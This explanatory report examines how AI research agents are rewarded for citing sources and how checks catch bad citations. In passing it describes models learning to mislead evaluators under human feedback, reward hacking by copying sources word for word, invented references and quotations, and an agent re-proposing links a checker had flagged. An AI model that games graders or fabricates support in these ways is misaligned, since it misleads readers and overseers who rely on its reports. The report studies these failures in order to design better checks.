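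There is some direct evidence that human feedback can produce this sort of effect. A 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, which Naboulsi describes as the closest earlier result to his own, found that models trained on human feedback learned to mislead their evaluators, although nobody had trained them to do so. That study wasn't about citations, however. Naboulsi's study compares checkpoints that other organisations had already trained and doesn't change the reward during training, so it can't isolate the reward's effect.

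### Systems trained with a reward for citing

Developers have rewarded models for citing since at least 2021. Leung and colleagues describe the early systems. OpenAI trained WebGPT, which browsed the web to answer questions, with a reward based on human preferences between answers with citations. DeepMind rewarded GopherCite using a separate model's score of whether each quoted passage supported the claim. Self-RAG later trained a model to add marks to each citation as it wrote, including one for whether the source supported the text. A judge model supplied the training examples.

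Human raters may not notice when a cited passage doesn't fit the claim, and a support model rewards any citation it classifies as support. Leung and colleagues point out that two judges with similar overall accuracy can err in opposite directions, and that training will reinforce the direction of the judge's error. If the judge tends to accept weak citations, the model will learn to write them.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) describe how such a reward works for a deep-research agent with 8 billion parameters. They first trained the agent on about 16,000 example runs, mostly from GPT-5, and then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. The main score came from rubrics that a model wrote and revised for each question during training. Smaller rewards covered the answer's format, the number of searches and the citations.

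The format reward gives 0.5 points if the answer is correctly marked as an answer, 0.3 if it contains at least one citation and 0.2 if the agent ran at least one search. A single citation to any source gets the full 0.3, whether or not it supports the answer. The agent soon reached the maximum score, after which the reward could no longer improve its behavior.

The citation reward is much more demanding. A model judge goes through the answer claim by claim and gives two scores to each claim that has a citation. The recall score r is 1 if the cited text fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The precision score p is 1 if the cited text is relevant and 0 if it isn't. The two combine into

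f = 2rp ÷ (r + p),

with f = 0 if both are 0. A claim without a citation gets the full f = 1 if the judge thinks it doesn't need one, and 0 if it does. The total reward is 0.6 times the average of f plus 0.4 times the share of cited source labels that match something the agent really retrieved.

It's easy to work out what this pays for. Suppose a report makes ten claims, each citing a real, relevant passage.

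| What the ten citations do | Average f | Citation reward |
|---|---|---|
| All fully support their claims | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| All partly support their claims | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| Five fully support them, five don't | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| None supports its claim | 0.00 | 0.4 |

Fabricated sources lower the score because an invented label matches nothing. Real but irrelevant sources still earn 0.4. A report in which every citation is slightly off earns more than one in which half are perfect, so a model can score well with the partial support that makes audits of deep-research agents so hard to compare. Adding uncited claims that need no source also raises the reward. If the report with five good citations added ten such claims, its average f would rise from 0.50 to 0.75 and its reward from 0.7 to 0.85, even though its citations were no better.

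The agent's citations improved greatly during reinforcement learning. On a benchmark of questions about the scientific literature, its citation precision rose from 65.3 to 90.5 and its citation recall from 51.6 to 71.6. OpenAI's deep-research agent scored 77.4 and 43.1 on the same measures. The citation reward may not have caused the improvement, however. When Shao and colleagues split one training run into two, the average benchmark score was 60.6 with the citation reward and 61.2 without it. They attribute the gains to the rubrics.

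That conclusion is sound for the overall quality of the answers, but the comparison is weak evidence about citations. If the average covers the four benchmarks in the main results, citation precision and recall make up half of one benchmark's score, or an eighth of the total. If both fell by ten points, the average would drop by only 1.25. The training log also suggests that the citation reward mattered. Shao and colleagues turned it off after step 650, because it had levelled off and the calls to the judge were slowing training badly. They turned it back on from step 3,350 until the run ended at step 4,000, because citation performance had been dropping. The agent seems to have kept most of its citing habits without the reward for a while, but not indefinitely.

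The same project gives a small example of reward hacking with citations. A model can make sure that a source supports its claim by copying the source word for word, and Shao and colleagues give this as an example of behaviour that their evolving rubrics can detect and penalise. The copied sentence passes the support check, but copying makes a poor report because the reader wanted someone to combine the sources and draw conclusions.

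The earlier training on example runs shows how a model can learn to format citations without learning to support its claims with them. Before using GPT-5's runs, the team discarded those with badly formed citations or searches, but for long answers this filter didn't check whether the sources supported the text. Training on the full set of examples slightly lowered the agent's citation scores on the scientific benchmark, and later reinforcement learning brought them back up. This fits the finding that most of the rise in fabrication in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 came from supervised fine-tuning, although an agent that cites retrieved passages by label has far less opportunity to invent sources.

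These systems suggest that rewarding citations isn't harmful as long as the grader looks at the sources. Companies rarely publish the rewards they use to train their commercial agents, so outsiders usually can't tell whether the graders did so.

### Choosing the source after the sentence

None of this fully explains why agents with access to real documents still cite sources that don't support their claims. Naboulsi's study can't help explain it, because it didn't measure how often models made this mistake. He had planned a separate category for real works cited for the wrong claim, but his judge's instructions didn't include that verdict and told the judge not to grade whether the claim had support, so the category stayed empty.

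One explanation is that models often write a statement first and then look for a source that matches it. Wallat and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They distinguish correct citations, whose sources support the statement, from faithful ones, whose sources the model actually used to produce it. A citation can be correct but unfaithful if the model wrote the statement from memory and then found a document that happens to agree. In the paper's experiments, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

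Models may write a claim from memory and then look for a source to cite, as people sometimes do. This usually works for well-known facts, because many sources state them. It goes wrong when the remembered claim differs slightly from the source, such as in the date or the size of an effect, because a document on the right topic still looks like a match. This would explain why audits of deep-research agents found that most cited pages are on topic but many don't contain the claim. It would also explain why uncited statements in some of those reports were usually true, and why citations tend to support claims less often as an agent collects more documents to choose from.

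Some systems build this order into their design, as Anthropic's research feature does with its separate citation agent. DR Tulu reverses the order within each sentence, since its format makes the model write a source's label before the words the source is meant to support. That might keep the text closer to the source, but the model can still choose a claim before it writes the label.

A sample report published by Shao and colleagues suggests that training an agent to cite evidence doesn't always work. The report is about a rare genetic variant. Near the end, the agent recommends laboratory experiments and cites a source for the statement that catalogues of variants "emphasize the need for functional characterization". The cited page is titled "Total 90 pathogenic variants reported for Spinocerebellar ataxia type 6", so it is probably a list of variants and unlikely to support that statement.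 The recommendation sounds sensible, but it reads like the agent's own conclusion, which didn't need a source. The agent's instructions told it to support every non-trivial claim with retrieved evidence, and its citation reward penalised claims that lacked a citation they needed.

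## Which checks catch which failure, and what gets past each?

Automated checks can remove most dead links, but they are inconsistent at finding invented references and often misjudge whether a source supports a claim. They are therefore weakest on the more common problem, since non-supporting citations are much more common than fabricated ones. A person can catch some of what the checks miss by reading a few sources chosen at random, because common faults show up quickly in a small sample.

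### Counting the citations

A format check catches reports with no citations or with citations too badly formed to follow. In the audit by Onweller and colleagues, Pixtral Large produced a report with valid citations in only 17% of attempts. A script could also have found the two NeurIPS references that still contained unfilled template text.

All the other failures pass, including ten invented papers, ten copies of one press release, and a false statement that someone has verified the sources.

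The format check is still worth running, because the other checks depend on it. A script can't look up a reference that has no title or address. Checks of claim-citation pairs also skip any claim without a citation, so a report could pass them by leaving its weakest claims uncited.

### Opening the links

Rao and colleagues released urlhealth, an 83-line link checker that sorts addresses into live, dead ("stale" in the team's audit), probably invented and unknown. It uses the same Wayback Machine test as the audit but, unlike the audit, classes refused requests and failed connections as unknown.

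The team gave urlhealth to three models as a tool and asked them 435 of the ExpertQA questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 could call it while they searched and wrote. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its answer first and checked the links in a separate turn, because Google's interface didn't allow search and urlhealth at the same time.

| Model | Broken links without the tool | Broken links with it | Reduction | Unknown with it |
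|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 26 times | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 79 times | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 6.4 times | 20.2% |

The final rates are more informative than the reductions, because dividing by a final rate close to zero gives a huge ratio. The starting rates also look unstable, since GPT-5.1's is nearly twice its rate in the team's main audit of ExpertQA and Claude's is about half its rate there.

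Even the final rates may be slightly too good. A separate breakdown by Rao and colleagues puts 2.4% of GPT-5.1's addresses in the dead and probably invented classes, though the breakdown covers every address a model proposed and may include some it later dropped. Some addresses in the unknown class are also dead. The team opened 600 of them in a real browser and found that 11% were. If that share holds for each model, another 1% to 2% of all addresses are dead. An address on an invented domain would also be classed as unknown, because the connection would fail.

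Still, a small, free tool removed most of the broken links, though the models had to act on its findings. In a preliminary run, the smaller GPT-5-nano called the tool and then kept proposing addresses that it had flagged. After up to 14 rounds of correction, 7.5% of the model's final links were not live, and 48 invented addresses remained. A safer design would have a script outside the model delete flagged links or hold back the report.

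A link check misses an invented paper whose link goes to a journal's home page, and it passes every non-supporting citation. Letting a model correct its own links could add more non-supporting citations, because the model might replace a dead link with any live page on the same subject, and the replacement would pass the check. The experiment didn't measure whether the replacement pages supported the claims.

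### Looking up the reference

References without links have to be looked up in a database. Naboulsi had a program look up 40,840 citations in Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and PubMed, which index academic work, and in CourtListener, which holds US court decisions. The program classed 21.7% as real and 42.9% as fabricated, and could not tell whether the other 35.4% were real.

Its verdicts matched his own blind labels on only 46% of 50 citations from a pilot study. As 44 of the 50 were real, someone who assumed that every citation was real would have been right 88% of the time. The program did so badly for several reasons:

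- A missing record can mean that the work doesn't exist or that the database doesn't hold it. The academic indexes don't cover US case law, so when CourtListener had no match for a case, the program recorded the citation as unverifiable. Otherwise it would have counted many real but obscure decisions as inventions.
- The access key for Semantic Scholar was unavailable in the main run. Losing a database can make a real citation look fabricated or unverifiable, but not the reverse.
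- A lookup can't tell whether a real work supports the claim attached to it.

The lookup also confirmed some fabricated citations, which is a worse error for a reader who trusts it. Naboulsi hand-checked 20 citations that the databases had confirmed and found that eight were fabricated. A model judge with web search then re-examined 6,852 confirmed citations and classified 26.8% of them as fabricated. A hand check of 60 such verdicts found only 48 correct, so the true share may be closer to a fifth. A fabricated citation can pass, for example, if its identifier belongs to a different, real paper.

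Adding the judge raised agreement on the pilot sample from 46% to 96%. On a harder sample of 150 citations that included more fabricated ones, the judge's weighted accuracy was 72%, compared with 55% for assuming every citation was real. It found 78% of the fabricated citations.

A judge that searches the web is less predictable than a database. When Naboulsi had it examine 500 citations again with identical prompts, about one verdict in six changed. Partway through the main run, the share of citations it labeled fabricated rose from 37% to 49% and stayed there, although the mix of citations had barely changed, and he could not find the cause. Of the court cases it settled with one lookup, it labeled 90% real, but a single search may confirm a case's name without confirming the volume and page.

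### Tools built to detect fake references

Shi and colleagues tested eight checkers on two sets of references. The first contained 3,586 real references and 2,500 that the team made by altering real ones, for example by changing a keyword in the title or adding an author. The second contained 2,889 correct references and 467 faulty ones from actual manuscripts. The table shows five of the checkers.

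| Checker | Altered set: fakes caught | Altered set: real ones flagged | Manuscripts: fakes caught | Manuscripts: real ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own system | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |

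GPT-5.2 flagged no real references on the altered set but nearly half of them on the manuscripts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved, flagging almost all real references on the altered set and about a quarter on the manuscripts. Shi and colleagues describe the results on the two sets as strongly consistent, which is true of Gemini 3 Pro and their own system but not of these two models or GPTZero. Their statistical test of the similarity compared only the share of fakes that GPTZero caught, not its false alarms.

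The team also found that general-purpose models did not reliably search when told to, and that outsiders could not see where the models' evidence came from. A model that checks a reference from memory might accept a tidy entry and reject a messy one, which could explain why GPT-5.2 did much worse on real manuscripts.

The team's own system did best by far. It searches the web, compares each field of the reference with what it finds, and checks scholarly databases when the result is unclear. GPT-5.2 took more than four times as long on the manuscripts. But the developers tested their own system, and they counted a real paper cited with one wrong detail as fake, so the test covers more than nonexistent papers.

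False alarms matter because most references are real. In a paper with 40 correct references, the team's system would flag about two, and GPT-5.2 and GPTZero would each flag about 19. An author can check two, but few would check 19. The problem is worse for large scans. Xu and colleagues examined 2.2 million references in conference papers and confirmed only 739 as invalid. A checker that flags 5.2% of real references would produce about 114,000 false alarms in a scan that size. These tools are best used to choose which references a person should look up, and can't safely be used alone to reject a paper.

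### Asking a model whether the source supports the claim

Leung and colleagues compared how well eight model judges could tell whether a cited source supports a claim. They had a model write clean overviews of 25 topics and combined these into one long report. They then altered about 60% of the claims, using 19 kinds of edit such as changing a date, reversing cause and effect, or getting one key detail wrong. The final report had 624 claim-citation pairs.

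Six models labelled every pair for topic and support, and a person reviewed all 1,248 labels. The models disagreed on 378 of them, and the person made the final decision on those. By these labels, 79.3% of the sources were on topic, but only 18.4% (about 115 pairs) supported the claim. The pair containing the Taylor-series claim from the first section was labelled on topic but unsupported.

A judge can go wrong by accepting an unsupported citation (a false positive) or rejecting a supported one (a false negative). Its precision P is the share of accepted citations that really are supported, and its recall R is the share of supported citations that it accepts. The F1 score combines them:

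F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

F1 is high only if both are high. The false positive rate is the share of unsupported citations that the judge accepts.

| Judge | F1 on topic | F1 on support (95% interval) | Cost relative to the cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.866 | 0.750 (0.68–0.82) | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.700 | 0.726 (0.65–0.79) | 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.823 | 0.724 (0.66–0.78) | 1.8 |
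| GPT-5-mini | 0.908 | 0.710 (0.64–0.78) | 2.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.746 | 0.708 (0.64–0.77) | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.888 | 0.671 (0.60–0.73) | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.819 | 0.670 (0.59–0.75) | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.851 | 0.649 (0.56–0.72) | 1 |

More expensive judges do little better here. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite came within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.6 on support for under a twentieth of the price. Leung and colleagues conclude from the overlapping intervals that no judge is distinguishable from the rest on support. That is slightly too strong, because all eight judges scored the same pairs, and comparing two judges pair by pair could reveal a difference even when their intervals overlap. But the gaps are small enough that price and leniency probably matter more.

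Judges with similar F1 scores can behave very differently. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.671 and rejected 18.3% of the supported citations, so its recall was 0.817. Rearranging the formula gives its precision:

P = F1 × R ÷ (2R − F1) = 0.671 × 0.817 ÷ (1.634 − 0.671) ≈ 0.57.

When this judge marked a source as supporting a claim, it was right only 57% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B had almost the same F1, and its precision, calculated the same way, was 84%, but it rejected 47.0% of the supported citations.

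| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported citations it accepted | 94 of 115 | 61 of 115 |
| Unsupported citations it accepted | 71 of 509 | 12 of 509 |
| False positive rate | 14% | 2.4% |
| Its "supported" verdicts that were right | 57% | 84% |

GPT-5.4-mini wrongly accepted 71 citations and wrongly rejected 21, while GPT-OSS-120B wrongly accepted 12 and wrongly rejected 54. Leung and colleagues say that the judges' main failing was to reject good citations, which fits GPT-OSS-120B but not GPT-5.4-mini. Across the eight judges, even the subtlest edits led to rejection about 86% of the time, so many of GPT-5.4-mini's wrong acceptances may have been on unaltered claims. A judge may accept a claim because it learned in training that the claim is true, even though the cited page doesn't mention it.

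The 57% also depends on the test, in which fewer than one in five citations were supported. In the audit by Onweller and colleagues, an average of about 55% of citations from the big companies' models were supported. At that rate, with the same error rates, GPT-5.4-mini would accept about 45 good citations and six bad ones out of every 100, so its "supported" verdicts would be right 88% of the time. A judge's approval is therefore least reliable on reports with the fewest supported citations.

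These results are tentative because all the pairs come from one report, and most of its faults are deliberate edits, which may be easier to notice than the mistakes agents make on their own. Two of the eight judges also helped produce the labels. On the support labels where the six labelling models disagreed, each model matched the person's final decision only 43% to 67% of the time, which suggests that another model's opinion won't settle the hard cases.

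### One report through every check

Suppose two agents each write a report with 40 citations. One performs like Claude Opus 4.5 in the audit by Onweller and colleagues, and the other like GPT-5.4. The first part of the table uses the audit's published rates as the true rates. The second part adds GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, with the error rates worked out above.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
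| Citations that pass a format check | 40 | 40 |
| Links that open | 39 | 40 |
| Pages on topic | 38 | 37 |
| Pages that support the claim | 31 | 19 |
| Good citations the judge accepts | 25 | 16 |
| Bad citations the judge accepts | 1 | 3 |
| Bad citations the judge rejects | 8 | 18 |
| Good citations the judge rejects | 6 | 3 |

GPT-5.4's report passes the link check, although more than half of its citations don't support their claims. The better report has one fault on the same check, so ranking the two by working links would put them in the wrong order.

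The judge does much better and catches most of the bad citations in both reports. Its rejections are less reliable in the better report, where six of the 14 are mistakes, compared with three of 21 in GPT-5.4's. A person who checks only the rejected citations would open 14 or 21 pages instead of 40 and miss one to three bad ones, which seems worthwhile for anyone who can't read everything. Automatically deleting every rejected citation would be a mistake, because the better report would lose six sources that do support its claims.

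### Reading a few at random

A spot check needs no software, and its success depends on how many citations are bad. If a report has N citations, b of them bad, and a person checks n at random, the chance of finding at least one bad citation is

1 − C(N − b, n) ÷ C(N, n),

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. The *Flycatcher* brief cited 60 cases, 14 of them invented. The chance that five random picks are all real is 46/60 × 45/59 × 44/58 × 43/57 × 42/56, or about 25%. Five lookups would therefore have exposed an invented case about 75% of the time, and ten lookups about 95%.

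How a checker examines each citation matters as much as how many they check. The brief against the Chicago families cited 58 cases, one of which did not exist. Looking up five at random would have had a less than 9% chance of finding it. If the fourteen misstated holdings and quotations each concerned a different case, reading five of the cited decisions would have had about a 76% chance of finding at least one of them. Reading takes far longer than a lookup, but five short readings are still little work for a case with a $24 million verdict.

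If a person reads five pages in each of the two invented reports, the same calculation gives a 98% chance of finding a fault in GPT-5.4's and a 74% chance in Claude Opus 4.5's. A sample that small will usually miss a single invented reference, so scripts should look up every reference, and people should read a sample to check whether the sources support the claims.

A few clean spot checks are weak evidence that a report's citations are sound. If 40% of a long report's citations were bad, five random checks would still all come back clean about 8% of the time. After five clean checks, a reader can be 95% confident only that no more than about 45% of the citations are bad. Twenty clean checks lower that limit to about 14%.

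The sample also has to be random, because people naturally check the citations that look important and would probably skip an undisputed point like the one in *Dec v. Mullin*.

A pass mark below 100% weakens the check considerably. *FundingClaw* gives full marks when four out of five references are confirmed, so a proposal with a fifth of its key references invented would still get full marks about 74% of the time. Requiring all five would cut that to 33%, but each failure would then need a second check, since a database may lack a real paper.

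### How the wording changes what passes

Requesters can build some of these checks into the criterion itself. The table compares five wordings.

| Criterion | What can still satisfy it | What it costs to verify |
|---|---|---|
| "Cites at least ten sources" | Ten invented papers | Almost nothing, since a script can count them |
| "Every link opens" | An invented paper linked to a journal's home page, or a real page that doesn't back the claim | One request per link, plus a person for the 10–20% that a script can't classify |
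| "Every reference matches a public record" | A real paper that doesn't support the claim | Several searches per reference, plus a person for those without a match |
| "Each claim quotes the passage relied on" | A real quotation taken out of context | A text search of each page, then a short reading for each claim |
| "Each figure cites the document that first reported it" | A press release whose figure nobody has tested | A person has to trace every figure |

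Requiring a quotation seems to give the most benefit for the effort in most reports, because the agent does much of the checker's work. Without a quotation, a checker may have to read a 40-page document to confirm that a claim isn't in it. With one, a script can search the document for the exact words, and a person or a model judge can compare the claim with a short passage. A quotation would also help judges that see only the start of a page, as the topic judge did in the audit by Onweller and colleagues.

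A model that can't find a suitable passage may invent one, as chatbots have done in many court filings. Searching the cited document for the quoted words catches this, and it doesn't take the judgement needed to decide whether a paraphrase is fair. The search will sometimes fail on real quotations, for instance when the page is behind a paywall or a scanned document has been converted badly, so a person should check the failures.

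A quotation can be accurate and still mislead. In the Second Life case that Westlaw's tool misread, a quotation about players' intellectual property would have matched the decision word for word, because the court was repeating the company's announcement. Asking for the surrounding sentences as well would help. Requiring a quotation also doesn't suit claims such as "most trials since 2020 found no effect", which rest on a count of many trials and not on a single passage. Such a claim needs a list of the trials and their results. Asking for a quotation would push the writer towards whichever review article happens to say something similar.

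None of the studies above measured how often agents meet the quotation requirement honestly, so its advantage is inferred from this reasoning. Testing that inference would be fairly easy: give the same agents the same questions with each wording, and have people read the cited pages.

### Will strict checks make reports say less?

A model can satisfy a strict checker by citing less or claiming less. Leung and colleagues warn that training with a judge that rejects many good citations might teach a model to "over-hedge or under-cite". They didn't train a model to test this, but the judges' error rates give an idea of how serious the problem could be.

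The Claude Opus 4.5 report has 31 good citations and nine bad ones. Deleting every citation that GPT-OSS-120B rejects would leave about 16 good ones and almost no bad ones. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, about 25 good ones and one bad one would remain. GPT-OSS-120B, the stricter judge, would therefore remove one more bad citation but also nine more good ones. That is a poor tradeoff for a literature review but might be right for a legal brief, where a single false citation can do serious harm.

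Some models had lower URL counts with urlhealth, but the tool may not be the reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 18 URLs per question, compared with 28 in the main ExpertQA audit, and GPT-5.1 had 11, compared with 46. Gemini 2.5 Pro's count barely changed. Rao and colleagues don't attribute the drops to the tool. The main audit took its URLs from the search results, so it counted pages that the answers may never have used.

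Naboulsi's comparison of prompts is better evidence that models respond to what a request rewards, although he changed an instruction, not a check. Answers averaged 0.87 citations with no instruction, 0.46 when models were told that uncertainty was welcome, and 1.48 when they were asked for at least two.

Fewer citations can be an improvement, since a report with 20 sound citations is more useful than one with 40, half of them wrong. The danger is that the model removes a wrong citation but keeps the claim, as the lawyers in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* did. The report would then score better on every check of claim-citation pairs.

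A strict support check therefore needs a second check that looks for claims without sources, as the citation reward for DR Tulu did. The request should also let the agent write "no source found" beside a claim, and it should not set a minimum number of citations. The label shows readers which claims to look into and gives the agent less reason to invent a reference.
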